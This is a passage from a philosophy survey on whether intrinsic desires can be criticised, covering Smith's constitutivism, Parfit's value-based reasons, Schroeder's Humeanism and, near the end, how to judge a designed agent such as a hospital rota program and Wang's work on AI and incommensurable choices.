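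Perhaps one of the reasoners started from bad premises. Reflective equilibrium is only as reliable as the judgements people put into it, a point Smith credits to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. The natural reply is that good premises are the ones that lead to knowledge of what is desirable. But Smith had defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would all want, so he would need to know what they would want before he could say who counts as an ideal reasoner.

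In the book, Smith had tried to exclude people guilty of "group-think" or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he had no way to identify these faults without already assuming which desires ideal reasoners would have. Shinger may look arrogant to Shcanlon for refusing to give up utilitarianism, and Shinger could say the same about Shcanlon. Smith concludes that he failed to show that anything is intrinsically desirable. Suikkanen (2024), in *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem*, also finds it problematic to explain moral judgements by what our fully rational selves would want.

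### Starting from what an agent is

Smith's new argument belongs to *constitutivism*, which derives standards for agents from what it is to be an agent. The argument doesn't begin with anyone's moral judgements. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) hoped that such a theory would show that we would all choose to act morally if we responded rationally to our circumstances.

Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A parasite lives off a host, so the best parasites are the ones that do this most successfully. We can rank them without approving of parasites. An agent, in Smith's broad sense, is anything that acts on intrinsic desires and beliefs about means. This includes babies and sharks, though he thinks only beings who can understand that they are open to criticism have normative reasons. Smith's argument, somewhat simplified, is as follows:

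1. We can rank agents as better or worse agents, because agents have the function of using their beliefs to satisfy their desires.
2. An ideal agent reliably does what she has reason to do. She would have done so in other circumstances too, so her success isn't luck.
3. Suppose two theories of reasons are equally simple. We should prefer the one on which ideal agents more reliably do what they have reason to do.
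4. On the Humean theory, an ideal agent's success is fragile, because she may come into conflict with her later self and with other people.
5. Her success is less fragile if all ideal agents have two strong intrinsic desires and it is a fault of reason to lack them. One is that everyone should have the capacities to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. The other is not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities, as long as that person isn't interfering with others.
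6. So we should prefer a theory on which lacking these desires is a fault of reason.

In the fourth step, Smith starts with a generous version of the Humean theory, in which a person's reasons depend on what her ideal counterpart would want for her. The counterpart has her intrinsic desires, made as coherent as possible, and knows everything about how to satisfy them. Smith adds self-control, since an agent who can resist temptation does what she has reason to do more reliably than one who can't. He thinks a Humean can accept this, because self-control could be as simple as a habit of pinching yourself whenever you are about to act against your better judgement, if the pain brings your desires back into line.

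Suppose a climber of twenty-five doesn't care what he will want at sixty. He climbs for years with an injured knee, because that is what his desires give him most reason to do. At sixty he wants nothing more than to walk in the hills with his grandchildren, but he can't. By doing what he had reason to do when he was young, he destroyed his ability to do what he has reason to do now. Other people could also have destroyed that ability by injuring him.

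A Humean can stipulate that an ideal agent's desires at different times happen to fit together, and that other people either want compatible things, are too weak to stop him, or live too far away to matter. But a Humean can't say that the young climber is at fault for lacking concern for his later self, because his desires may be perfectly coherent. Smith finds this paradoxical, because the Humean admits that an ideal agent needs certain desires to do what he has reason to do throughout his life, but denies that he would be at fault for lacking them.

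The word "fault" matters because self-control can counteract a fault. Suppose the climber loses his concern for his later self one summer. On the Humean theory, he may also lose his reason to protect his knee, and then self-control has nothing to make him do. On Smith's theory he still has the reason, and if he believes that he has it, self-control can get him to rest the knee anyway. In the same way, someone who briefly stops caring about the climber can still use self-control to keep from pushing him off a ledge.

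### Is reliability the right measure?

Some theories might make ideal agents reliable by requiring very little of them. If a theory implied that people only ever have reason to do what they are about to do anyway, everyone would always do what they had reason to do, however their circumstances changed. Smith would presumably reply that this leaves out what agents are for, which is satisfying their desires. That seems right, but it means that reliability can't be the only measure. We need some idea of what people have reason to do before we can decide which theories to compare.

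The third step also infers what reasons people have from what would make ideal agents more reliable. It would help the climber if everyone else had a reason not to push him, just as it would help a lender if all borrowers had an unbreakable reason to repay their debts, but that doesn't show that people have these reasons. Smith can answer that he is comparing accounts of what an ideal agent is rather than arguing from convenience, and that an agent who is easily thwarted is less than ideal. But then he needs to show that the correct theory of reasons must make ideal agents as secure as possible. A Humean may think that even the best possible agents are vulnerable, because a person's reasons depend on her desires and desires can conflict.

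Much of the additional reliability comes from the agent's surroundings. Smith says that ideal agents are ideal partly because they live among other ideal agents. We don't usually rank members of a kind this way. A lock is less likely to fail in a town without burglars than in a city full of them, but that doesn't make it a better lock. To judge how good an agent the climber is, it seems fairer to ask how he would cope among people who might push him. Smith thinks his theory does better here too, because even people who lost the desire not to interfere would have a reason not to push him and could restrain themselves. But the climber would then be relying on their self-control, not on his own abilities.

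Smith acknowledges that he has argued only that his theory is better than the Humean one, not that it is the best available. A theory that gave ideal agents a different set of desires might make them even more reliable.

### From one's own agency to everyone's

The argument is more persuasive about the climber's own future than about other people. If he wants his later self to be able to walk, and doesn't want to interfere with what he will want later, he will be better at doing what he has reason to do over his whole life. A desire not to interfere with the woman at the hospital doesn't help him in this way. It makes her more secure, but his own security depends on whether she has a similar desire about him.

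Smith closes this gap by describing all ideal agents at once. If being an ideal agent includes having these desires, then neither the climber nor the woman can be ideal without them. When every agent has them, every agent benefits. But this shows only that a community of ideal agents would do well if they all had the desires, not that each would be a worse agent without them. Smith's own example of parasites illustrates the difference. A tapeworm would be more secure if no other tapeworm competed for its host, but it isn't a defective tapeworm if it would crowd the others out.

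Smith considers an agent who is strong enough to dominate everyone else, and replies that his success is fragile because he might have been weaker. This is a good reply to the tyrant, but it works less well against someone whose desires are conditional, such as a person who wants to help others and not interfere with them only if they have the same attitude towards him. If everyone had this desire, they would all be as safe as they are in Smith's ideal world. If some people then stopped caring about others, the conditional helper could defend himself better, because he would have no desire to strengthen the people who threatened him. In Smith's account, the desire not to interfere already makes an exception for people who are interfering with others, but the desire that everyone should have the capacities of agency does not.

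A defender of Smith could call the conditional desire arbitrary, since two people who differ only in whether they would return a favour are equally agents. This may be true, but it uses the idea of arbitrariness that Smith's earlier theory relied on. If the new argument needs that idea, Hubin can ask again what mistake someone makes by caring about one person and not another. The defender could also argue that conditional helpers might misread each other and fall into conflict. How often that happened would depend on how well they understood one another, which may vary among possible agents.

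### Why care about being a good agent?

Even if all these steps succeed, and the friend can show the woman that she would be a better agent if she cared about the patients across the corridor, she might still ask why she should care about being a better agent.

David Enoch raised a general version of this objection to constitutivism in his 2006 article *Agency, Shmagency*. He imagined someone who is told that she can't be an agent unless she has a certain aim. She answers that she is happy to be a *shmagent*, someone who does everything agents do but lacks that aim. She asks why, even if agents must have the aim, she should be an agent rather than a shmagent.

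Luca Ferrero and David Velleman have both replied that nobody can ask for such a reason from outside agency, because looking for reasons and weighing them is already acting as an agent. Unlike a chess player, who can leave the board, the woman can't stop being an agent while she thinks about whether to be one. Smith similarly argues that anyone who wonders what she can know by thinking alone is already trying to find something out, and can discover in this way that she is an agent.

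Enoch had considered the possibility that agency is inescapable and didn't think it answered the question. If someone locked you in a room and forced you to play chess, you still wouldn't have a reason to care about winning. A constitutivist may say that the comparison is unfair because the prisoner can draw on reasons from outside chess, while there are no reasons outside agency. This is a substantial reply, since it is unclear what someone is asking for if she rejects every reason an agent could have.

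The reply helps Smith less than it helps some other constitutivists. If people had to have certain desires to be agents at all, the woman would already have them, and the friend could ask her to act consistently with them. But Smith's two desires are required only for being an *ideal* agent. The woman can therefore admit that she is a mediocre agent, without pretending to be a shmagent, and still ask why she should aim to be an excellent one.

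Smith can answer that to ask for a reason is to ask what her ideal counterpart would want her to do. On his view, all ideal agents want everyone to have the capacities of agency, so she has a reason to promote this whether or not she cares about being a good agent. The answer is consistent, but it depends on his account of reasons, and she may reply "So what?", as she could to Lewis. A Humean counterpart at least starts from her own desires and makes them coherent, while Smith's may also have desires that she couldn't reach from any of her present ones. The more he adds to the counterpart, the less obvious it is why she should do what it would want her to do.

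The dilemma from the beginning of the discussion therefore returns in a new form. The standard comes from what she is, so it seems closer to her than one a stranger imposes. But she is also many other things, including a sister and a competent nurse, and nobody thinks that every standard for being a good member of some kind gives her reasons. Smith needs to explain why the standard for agents is special, and his best explanation is that she can't ask what to do without being an agent.

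### What would follow for the two jobs

If Smith's argument succeeds, a critic can object to much more than violations of the consistency requirements that Broome discusses. Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger could have coherent desires. But he couldn't have that preference if he had a strong enough desire for everyone to have the capacities of agency, so Smith can say that the preference shows a fault of reason. The person who wants others to suffer and die is also at fault if he lacks the two desires. If he has them, it is less clear that anything is wrong with his cruel desire in itself. He has strong reasons not to act on it, but Smith's argument is mainly a criticism of people for lacking certain desires.

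The desires Smith argues for are also narrower than ordinary compassion. His ideal agents want people to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires. Relieving severe pain usually helps with this, because it is hard to do much while in agony. A mild pain that does not interfere with anything the patient wants to do would matter to these agents only because he wants it to stop. The woman's concern that people suffer less is therefore not one of the two desires Smith thinks everyone must have, although it will often lead her to do what those desires would.

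Smith now thinks we have three kinds of reasons: to help people, not to interfere with them, and otherwise to do whatever we want. He used to think that any reason must rest on a desire all rational beings would share, but he now accepts that the third kind rests on arbitrary desires. On this view, Sobel again has a reason to choose the ice cream he likes. Smith thinks this arbitrariness is what leaves people free to choose how to live.

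The woman has a reason to take the hospital post because it helps people, and she would have this reason even if she didn't care about them. She also has a reason to take the studio post because she wants her evenings free. If she gave helping people no weight at all, the friend could say she was at fault. But Smith doesn't derive how much weight she should give it. He admits that the content of the three reasons and their relative importance are both "extremely vague", an issue he connects with a critique by Michael Bukoski. Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 for helping could both be consistent with his argument.

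He suggests two ways to make the reasons more precise. People can agree on social rules, such as how much of their income they must contribute to hospitals. Or philosophers can return to reflective equilibrium, starting from the three reasons and the picture of an ideal community instead of the moral judgements they feel most confident about. He expects people will need some social rules even if the philosophers make good progress. On this view, two societies might reasonably settle on different rules, and the friend could criticize the woman for breaking her society's rule without claiming that it was the only rational one.

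Shinger and Shcanlon may still disagree even if they begin from better starting points. Both can accept that there are reasons to help and reasons not to interfere. Suppose they could help five people by interfering with one. Shinger will probably think the reason to help is stronger, and Shcanlon will disagree. Smith believes the nature of agency favours Shcanlon, because each ideal agent wants not to interfere herself, and not merely for there to be as little interference as possible. This explains why counting the people involved doesn't settle the case. But an ideal agent also wants the five to be helped, and we can't decide between the two desires without giving them weights.

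Smith and Gert also disagree about how strong moral reasons are. In *Moral Reasons and the Moral Problem*, Gert (2024) says that Smith used to claim only that moral requirements always give people reasons that bear on whether they are acting rationally. Smith now holds that people are rationally required, all things considered, to do what morality requires. Gert agrees that it is never irrational to act as morality requires, but criticizes the stronger view. If Gert is right, the woman might have a moral duty to stay at the hospital through an epidemic, and be rational to stay, without being irrational if she left.

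## Criticising desires by reasons that do not depend on desire

Smith's standard comes from what the woman is. The friend could instead say that the patients across the corridor are in pain, and that their pain is a reason for anyone to want it to stop, whatever she or an ideal version of her would want. This would be a *desire-independent reason*, one that an agent has whatever she desires.

Derek Parfit, T. M. Scanlon and Warren Quinn have all defended reasons that do not depend on desire. Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, calls his position *value-based*. On this view, people have reasons to want a thing when facts about it make it worth achieving, and reasons to avoid it when facts about it make it bad. An intrinsic desire can therefore be contrary to reason, if the facts about its object give stronger reasons not to want it than to want it.

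Parfit thinks that desires themselves never give reasons. He and the Humean still often agree about what people have reason to do, because most of what people want is worth having. Frustrated desires can also cause distress or distraction, which people have reason to avoid. If the woman would be miserable at the hospital without her evenings, her misery counts against the post. But on most Humean views the strength of a reason matches the strength of the desire behind it, while for Parfit it matches how much the thing is worth achieving. On his view, she could therefore give free time the wrong weight even if that weight matched her desires, although she can't learn the right weight from his view.

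The view needn't treat goodness as something beyond the facts that make a thing good. A good drug is safe and effective, and these facts are the reasons to take it. Parfit is inclined to think that calling it good only adds that it has features like these. Scanlon calls this the *buck-passing* account of value.

### What there is reason to want and what it is rational to want

Parfit bases reasons on the facts and rationality on a person's beliefs, so what someone has reason to do can differ from what it is rational for them to do. If someone falsely believes that their hotel is on fire, it may be rational for them to jump into the canal, but they have no reason to jump. If someone knows the relevant facts, it is rational for them to want what they have most reason to want.

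The beliefs that affect whether a desire is rational are about ordinary facts, such as how much something will hurt. If beliefs about what is worth avoiding also counted, a man could rationally want agony just because he was convinced that agony is nothing to avoid.

Parfit calls desires "irrational" only when they are clearly and strongly contrary to reason. He considers lesser failings open to rational criticism but does not call them irrational. He also exempts a large class of desires from rational criticism altogether. If one person likes a sensation that another hates, neither is mistaken, and thirst is neither rational nor irrational. But people can be criticized for their preferences about *future* pleasures and pains.

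A desire can also be useful to have without being rational. If a man knew that he would be tortured tomorrow, he might be better off wanting to be tortured, since he could then look forward to it. It might be rational for him to give himself this desire if he could, but the desire would still be irrational. Criticism of an intrinsic desire therefore has to address what the person wants, not the benefits of wanting it.

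Parfit argues that Humeans can't allow for this kind of criticism:

1. On the Humean view, every reason to have a desire comes from some desire.
2. A reason to want a thing for its own sake can't come from the desire for that very thing, because a desire can't justify itself.
3. It can't come from another desire either. That would give a reason to want the thing for its effects, or a reason to want to have the desire.
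4. So nobody has a reason to want anything for its own sake.
5. All other reasons rest on intrinsic desires, so they rest on something for which there is no reason.

Parfit concludes that desire-based theories are "built on sand". Shemmer rejects the second step for desires that a person endorses. Hubin accepts the fourth step, but his comparison with Hart's basic rule of law shows that he doesn't think reasons need a foundation that is itself supported by reasons.

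The value-based view also reaches a point where it can explain no further. Parfit can only say that the nature of pain gives people a reason to avoid it, not why it does. His explanation ends with a truth about reasons. Provided there are such truths, this looks less arbitrary than ending with a fact about somebody's psychology, as the Humean does.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example is a man who cares about his future suffering except when it will come on a Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone does. The argument runs as follows:

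1. The man prefers agony next Tuesday to mild pain on any other day.
2. He has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will hurt just as much and be just as much his own, and that Tuesday is only a division of the calendar.
3. That an ordeal would be much more painful is a strong reason not to prefer it.
4. That it would come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
5. So his preference is contrary to reason, and since he knows the facts, it is irrational.

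His preferences may be consistent. Parfit similarly criticises the more familiar preference for an hour of agony tomorrow over an hour of mild pain now. He thinks this preference is less irrational, because distance in time might be some reason to care a little less about pain.

Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, denies that an intrinsic desire can be irrational in a way that stops it from giving reasons, setting aside desires that are logically impossible to satisfy. He replies to Parfit that things are arbitrary only from some point of view. It may be morally arbitrary whether a pain is mine or yours, but it isn't arbitrary when I am looking after my own interests. Parfit therefore has to show that reason requires the man to adopt a point of view from which it doesn't matter whether a pain falls on a Tuesday.

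The man can't give a reason for his indifference. If he could, for example by saying that Tuesdays are special, the indifference would derive from that belief, so it wouldn't be basic. Hubin thinks the rest of us can't give a reason for hating pain either. Parfit would say that we can, by pointing to what pain is like.

Hubin could explain why this answer satisfies us. He discusses Elizabeth Anscombe's example of someone who wants a saucer of mud and has nothing to say about what makes it desirable. Richard Norman had argued that such a desire is unintelligible and gives no reason to act. Hubin agrees that it is hard to sympathize with the person who wants the mud, but thinks this is because we don't share the desire. Similarly, we understand someone who hates pain without asking for a further reason because nearly all of us hate it too, but sharing the aversion does not justify it.

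Hubin adds that even if some things were objectively undesirable, it would be better to call a desire for them *mistaken* than irrational. A belief can be false even when the believer has responded sensibly to the evidence. This doesn't help the Humean very much, because if it is a mistake to want agony on Tuesdays, the man's desire is open to criticism whichever word we use.

Sharon Street has defended the man on different grounds. She thinks the example loses its force once we describe him in full. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two ways to understand it. On the first, his preferences change at midnight, when Tuesday begins, and he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that day. His earlier selves are then effectively plotting to make his Tuesday self suffer, which is bizarre enough to explain much of our reaction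 to him. On the second, he still doesn't mind when Tuesday comes, but then it is hard to believe that he is in agony.

The second version clearly leaves Parfit without an example. In the first, the man still suffers, and it is natural to blame his Monday self for arranging it. A Humean can explain why his choice seems strange to us, but she can't say that he is making a mistake on Monday if his desires that day support the choice even after he has deliberated. Parfit could also remove the midnight change of heart by imagining that the man hates the pain while it lasts but never regrets his choice.

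### The argument from future agony

Parfit's later argument doesn't need an eccentric attitude to the calendar. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, notes that in *On What Matters* (2011) it is the only one of his three arguments against desire-based theories that Parfit calls decisive. In outline:

1. Everyone now has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. The Humean view can't guarantee that everyone has this reason.
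3. So the Humean view is false.

Parfit supports the second premise with cases like that of a smoker who doesn't care about her distant future and wouldn't care even after informed deliberation. If she gets lung cancer, her illness will frustrate many strong desires she will have then. But she doesn't have those desires yet, and the Humean view bases her reasons on what she wants now or would now want after deliberating.

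Sobel accepts the first premise. He has also suggested that Humeans could let future desires give present reasons, so the smoker's later wish to breathe easily would give a reason today. Parfit thinks that anyone who says this has adopted a value-based theory. Sobel has called Parfit's claim a "questionable terminological move".

Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, sides with Parfit after looking at why people are Humeans. Williams thought that a reason must be able to explain what a person does, and others think it must at least be able to motivate her. The smoker's future desires can do neither if she can't be brought to care about them. Sobel's suggestion gives the right answer about the smoker, but a Humean who accepts it loses the main arguments for her own view.

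It also has a problem, because what a person does now can affect what she wants later. Suppose a year at the hospital would leave the woman wanting above all to go on nursing, and a year at the studio would leave her wanting above all to go on drawing. Whichever post she took, she would satisfy the desires it gave her, so counting future desires wouldn't tell her which to take. In a talk at the LSE, Eden Lin argued that Humeans can't use future desires to escape Parfit's argument without accepting something implausible elsewhere. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, holds that future reasons only sometimes give a person present reasons.

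Smith also accepts the first premise, but rejects the second without counting future desires. Parfit distinguishes *procedural* rationality, which concerns how people deliberate, from *substantive* rationality, which concerns what they want. He thinks Humeans can appeal only to procedural rationality, and that this leaves people free to want almost anything. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith replies that Parfit overlooks what a Humean might be able to derive from a procedural starting point.

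Smith starts with the capacities to believe for reasons and to satisfy one's desires. These can conflict, as when someone believes what she wishes were true. He argues that they don't conflict only in a person who has the two desires he requires of an ideal agent. Agony interferes with both capacities. So a fully rational person would want to avoid it, and on Smith's theory this gives everyone a reason to avoid it, even someone who doesn't care.

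The doubts about Smith's ideal agents apply here too, and this explanation also seems to pick out the wrong feature of agony. An hour under a general anaesthetic stops a person from using these capacities at least as completely as an hour of agony does, but she has much more reason to avoid the agony. Smith can add that most people hate how agony feels, but that extra reason would depend on a desire the indifferent person lacks, and Parfit's worry was about that person.

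### The man who turns on radios

Quinn's man, who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off, raises a doubt about whether desires of the Humean's kind can give reasons at all. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. We can set out Quinn's argument like this:

1. Many Humeans think that a desire is a state that disposes a person to act.
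2. The man is in such a state with respect to radios.
3. It gives him no reason to turn them on.
4. So a state that merely disposes someone to act gives no reason.
5. When a desire does seem to justify an action, it is because the person sees something good in what she wants.

A Humean can accept the first four steps if she thinks desires involve more than a disposition. For example, the man might lack a feeling of attraction. Some philosophers think feelings of attraction and aversion can themselves give reasons, but Hubin's doubt about adding feelings to the man's disposition applies to this view too.

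Scanlon's account of desire supports the fifth step. He holds that when people want something, in the most familiar sense, its features keep striking them as reasons in its favour. He also calls desires *judgement-sensitive*, meaning that an ideally rational person would acquire them when she judged that there were good enough reasons for them, and lose them when she judged that there weren't. This account fits the woman's desire for the hospital post much better than thirst or the urge to stamp through puddles.

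Even if Scanlon is right, it doesn't follow that the reasons people seem to see exist. The woman may want to ease her patients' pain because their pain strikes her as a reason, but a Humean can say that this is just what it is like to have the desire. Quinn's argument counts against one account of what desires are, but showing that desire-independent reasons exist would take a further argument.

### Tastes and enjoyment

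Some reasons seem to depend only on desire. If a woman in an ice-cream shop wants chocolate rather than vanilla, that seems to be a good enough reason for her to order it. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) argues that neither Parfit nor Scanlon has explained such choices without basing reasons on desires.

Her reason to order chocolate is plausibly that she will enjoy it more, not that chocolate is objectively the better flavour. But Heathwood thinks enjoyment itself involves desire. Lying in the sun and solving a sudoku are both enjoyable, but they don't seem to share any one sensation. The screech of fingernails on a blackboard is horrible to some people and doesn't bother others, and it is hard to believe that either group is wrong about the sound. A perfume can become sickening after an hour even if it still smells exactly the same. Heathwood concludes that to enjoy an experience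 is to have it while wanting to be having it.

This seems to let desires back in as a source of reasons. Heathwood gives two replies:

- *The desire is in the future.* The woman's reason for ordering chocolate depends on what she will want while she is eating it. She would have the reason even if she didn't now care about enjoying herself.
- *The desire is only part of what gives the reason.* Suppose knowledge is good in itself, so that people have a reason to acquire it. Nobody can know something that isn't true, but it doesn't follow that people have a reason to make things true. In the same way, the combination of the taste and the desire for it can give a reason when the desire alone gives none.

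The first reply seems sufficient on its own. If a reason applies to someone who doesn't care about it and couldn't be made to care, it isn't the kind of reason Williams had in mind. The reply also explains how Parfit can exempt people's dislikes from criticism but still criticize the man who ignores future Tuesdays. The man's dislike of the sensation when he feels it on Tuesday is neither rational nor irrational, but it helps to make the sensation agony, and on Monday he has a reason to avoid that agony.

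Heathwood extends the point to theories on which people's lives go well when they get what they want. He borrows an example from Brandt, whose six-year-old son wants to ride a roller coaster when he turns fifty. If the son no longer wants to when the day comes, the ride won't do him any good. People benefit from getting something only if they want it at the time, so here too the relevant desires come after the choice.

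The second reply doesn't explain why the taste and the desire for it are good together if neither is good in itself. Heathwood thinks that some things can be good although none of their parts are, and that enjoyment is one of them. Someone who finds it obvious that enjoyment is good will probably accept this. A Humean may say that it is good because the person wants it, and that Heathwood has come closer to her view than he admits.

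### Schroeder's attempt to reach shared reasons from desires

Mark Schroeder tried to show that a Humean can accept reasons that everyone shares. *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) starts with Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. The dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley, and the difference clearly comes from what they want.

On Schroeder's account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote something she desires. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance. His reason to go to a party is that there will be dancing there. His desire is a background condition that makes this fact a reason, and he needn't think about the desire when he decides to go. This helps answer the complaint that Humeans portray everyone as self-absorbed, because someone's reason to help a patient can be simply that the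 patient is in pain.

Suppose some action would promote almost anything a person might want. Everyone would then have a reason to do it, and nobody would lose that reason by losing one particular desire. Avoiding false beliefs is a plausible example, since people are more likely to get whatever they want if their beliefs are true. Schroeder hopes that moral reasons work the same way.

For Schroeder, an action can promote a desire by making its satisfaction only slightly more likely. This helps the Humean, who might argue that easing a stranger's pain promotes almost any desire, because the stranger could one day return the favour. But such a low threshold also implies that we have absurd reasons. Cars contain iron, which people need, so Schroeder accepts that you have a reason to eat your car. He thinks we deny it because the reason is too weak to be worth mentioning.

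If the weight of a reason depended on the strength of the desire and on how much the action promoted it, the reason to help a stranger might be nearly as feeble. Schroeder therefore rejects that idea. He holds that a reason's weight is the weight it is *correct* to give it in deliberation, and that this depends on further reasons for giving it more weight or less. Only reasons of the right kind count, which he takes to be the ones shared by everyone who is engaged in weighing reasons. One set of reasons outweighs another in either of two cases:

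- The second set is empty and the first is not.
- The right kind of reasons to give more weight to the first set outweigh the right kind of reasons to give more weight to the second.

The second clause explains outweighing by further outweighing, but this need not be circular, because it moves the question to a new pair of sets of reasons. If one of those sets is empty, the first clause settles the matter without mentioning weight. Suppose everyone has some reason to give a patient's pain more weight than an hour of television, and nobody has a shared reason to do the opposite. Then the pain outweighs the television, however much the woman wants to watch it.

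The difficulty is that there may always be a shared reason on each side. If almost any desire can give people a reason to put the patient first, almost any desire may also give them a reason to put their own plans first, since people who never do so seldom get what they want. If we then asked how to weigh these reasons, we would find more reasons on each side, so the first clause would never apply.

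Schroeder has therefore described a way for weights to arise without assuming any. But to derive a particular weight from it, someone has to show that at some stage all the shared reasons support the same side. A critic who just says that it is obviously correct to put the patient first has assumed the weight he set out to explain. Even if the process stops, the result may not favour the patient.

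### What each side has to accept

Defenders of the value-based view have to explain how anyone knows about desire-independent reasons. Parfit thinks the concept of a reason can't be explained in other terms. In a passage Heathwood quotes, he concedes that views like his give no "helpful answers" about what words like "reason" mean. He relies on claims he considers almost too obvious to state, for example that we have a reason to prefer the less painful of two ordeals.

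That claim is about as obvious as anything in the subject. But natural selection would probably have made people hate pain, and think it sensible to hate pain, whether or not pain gave them reasons, so it is unclear how much their conviction proves. Obvious claims like this also leave many choices unsettled. The woman may find it obvious that her patients' pain matters and still not know whether to take the hospital post or the studio.

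Smith has a more theoretical objection. He thinks we can explain a reason for a *belief* as evidence that the belief is true. Following Judith Jarvis Thomson, he proposes that a reason for a *desire* is evidence that its object is desirable. If "desirable" only means that there is a reason to desire the thing, this explanation never ends. But if Parfit says that reasons for desires can't be explained at all, the two kinds of reason seem to have nothing in common. Smith compares this to having a single concept that covers numbers and dogs. Parfit could answer that reasons for beliefs can't be explained either, since calling something evidence may already mean that it gives a reason to believe.

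The view also has to explain why these reasons bind someone who doesn't care about them. The smoker may fully understand her friend when he tells her that she has a strong reason to stop, and still keep smoking. Heathwood grants that desires have a pull that other facts, such as the fact that an action would add to someone's knowledge, seem to lack.

A defender of the value-based view can say that someone can have a reason without being motivated by it. For example, a man who is unmoved by conclusive evidence still has a reason to believe what it supports. But beliefs are supposed to be true, so it is fairly clear what has gone wrong when he ignores the evidence. It is much more controversial whether intrinsic desires are supposed to get anything right.

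The hard case for the Humean is an agent whose aims are terrible but consistent. *Subjective Prohibitions* (2010) points out that Parfit's argument about agony would also count against nihilists, who think that nobody has any reasons. A more modest argument concerns what the Humean says people *do* have reason to do. Suppose Bob is wondering whether to torture a puppy, and torturing it would satisfy his desires better than anything else he could do, even after he had deliberated carefully. On a simple Humean view, Bob has most reason to torture the puppy, a claim that nihilists don't have to accept.

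Schroeder could say that Bob also has a reason to leave the puppy alone, but would need to show that this reason is weightier. Other Humeans can call Bob cruel, take the puppy away, and point out that telling him he is irrational probably wouldn't make him stop. But they have to admit that he may not have made a mistake.

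## Judging an agent whose goals were set by its designer

Unlike Bob, whose aims nobody gave him, some agents have aims written by an engineer. A critic can judge such an agent by the engineer's standards as well as the agent's own, and may blame the agent for the engineer's mistake.

Suppose the hospital installs a program that draws up the nurses' rota. It scores each possible rota out of ten for patient care and for staff rest, and adopts the one with the highest value of

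w × care + (1 − w) × rest.

The engineer who designed it set *w* at 0.6. The nurses say the rota is a mistake, which could mean any of four things:

1. *The agent pursues its objective badly.* It stopped searching too soon and adopted a rota with a total of 5.2, when another would have scored 5.6.
2. *The objective misstates what the designer meant.* She wanted nurses to look after patients well, but she measured care by the number of patients each nurse sees. The program scores highly by making nurses hurry from bed to bed.
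3. *The objective is bad by the designer's values.* It says exactly what she meant, but when a nurse faints from exhaustion she realizes that she cares more about rest than a weight of 0.4 allows.
4. *The agent itself has reason to reject the objective.*

The first charge uses the agent's own standard and resembles the charge of taking poor means to an end. The second compares the objective with what the engineer intended, and the third compares it with her values. Both would apply even if the program maximized its score perfectly, and the mistake would be hers. She can answer the second charge with a better measure of care, but to answer the third she has to reconsider what she wanted.

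The fourth charge depends on which view of reasons is right. On a Humean view, the charge requires the program to have some other motive that counts against its objective, and it has none. On Parfit's view, the nurses' exhaustion is a reason for anyone to change the rota, though perhaps not for a program. Wang argues that no AI responds to practical reasons, because that takes intentionality (having thoughts that are about something), which he says no known AI has. Suppose a driver and a driving algorithm would both always refuse to take a 50% risk of killing a pedestrian to save a little time. Wang thinks the driver is responding to a reason, while the algorithm only ranks the safe option higher. If he is right, the fourth charge fails against every current system, but his premise about intentionality is controversial, especially for language models.

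### Choices the agent cannot find hard

Wang's main concern is that current agents can't recognize when options are incommensurable, which he calls the *Identification Problem*. A weighted sum gives each rota one number, so any two rotas are either ranked or exactly tied. Suppose one rota scores 8 for care and 2 for rest, and another scores 3 and 7, as the two jobs did. The program's weight of 0.6 on care puts the first ahead. At 0.5 they would tie, but the slightest improvement to either rota would break the tie. The program therefore can't reproduce the woman's judgment that neither option is better, even after a small improvement to one of them.

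This would matter less if engineers had good grounds for their weights. Wang describes how self-driving cars choose a path by minimizing a single cost function that combines safety, comfort, progress, lane position and energy use. Engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

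Engineers can avoid choosing weights by using a *Pareto* method, which removes an option only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Wang's example is a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients fairer access but increases transport time and cost. The researchers identified the policies that were worse than others in this sense and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

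The options that survive may still be easy to choose between. If a third rota scored 7.9 for care and 6.5 for rest, almost anyone would prefer it to the first, since it would score only 0.1 points lower for care and 4.5 points higher for rest. But the first rota would survive because it would still be the best for care. The method also can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. If the engineer were exactly indifferent between two rotas, one better for care and the other for rest, both would survive, just as they would if she couldn't rank them.

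Language models seem to do better, because they can generate explanations of why a choice is hard. Wang replies that a model asked to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting what a decision-maker would say, and has no objective of its own to see good architecture or save money. This reply is reasonable for a model that only gives advice, but less convincing for one that books the trip itself, although Wang thinks both work the same way.

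Training an agent on people's choices won't solve the problem, since the choices don't show why people made them. Someone who goes to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking it over.

Wang's own proposal uses an idea from Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. An engineer could give the program several weighted sums instead of one. With weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the sums give different rankings of the first two rotas, as they did of the two jobs, so the program classifies the choice as hard, and would still do so if the first rota were slightly improved. If every sum ranked the same rota higher, the program would prefer that rota, and if every sum gave a tie, it would be indifferent.

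Wang proposes this *ensemble* but hasn't tested it. It would let an agent recognize hard choices, but only by the engineer's standards, because she decides which weights to include. If she leaves out a weight of 0.3, she needs a reason for thinking it impermissible. Rabinowicz's account of permissible preferences also left open what such a reason would be.

### Picking and resolving

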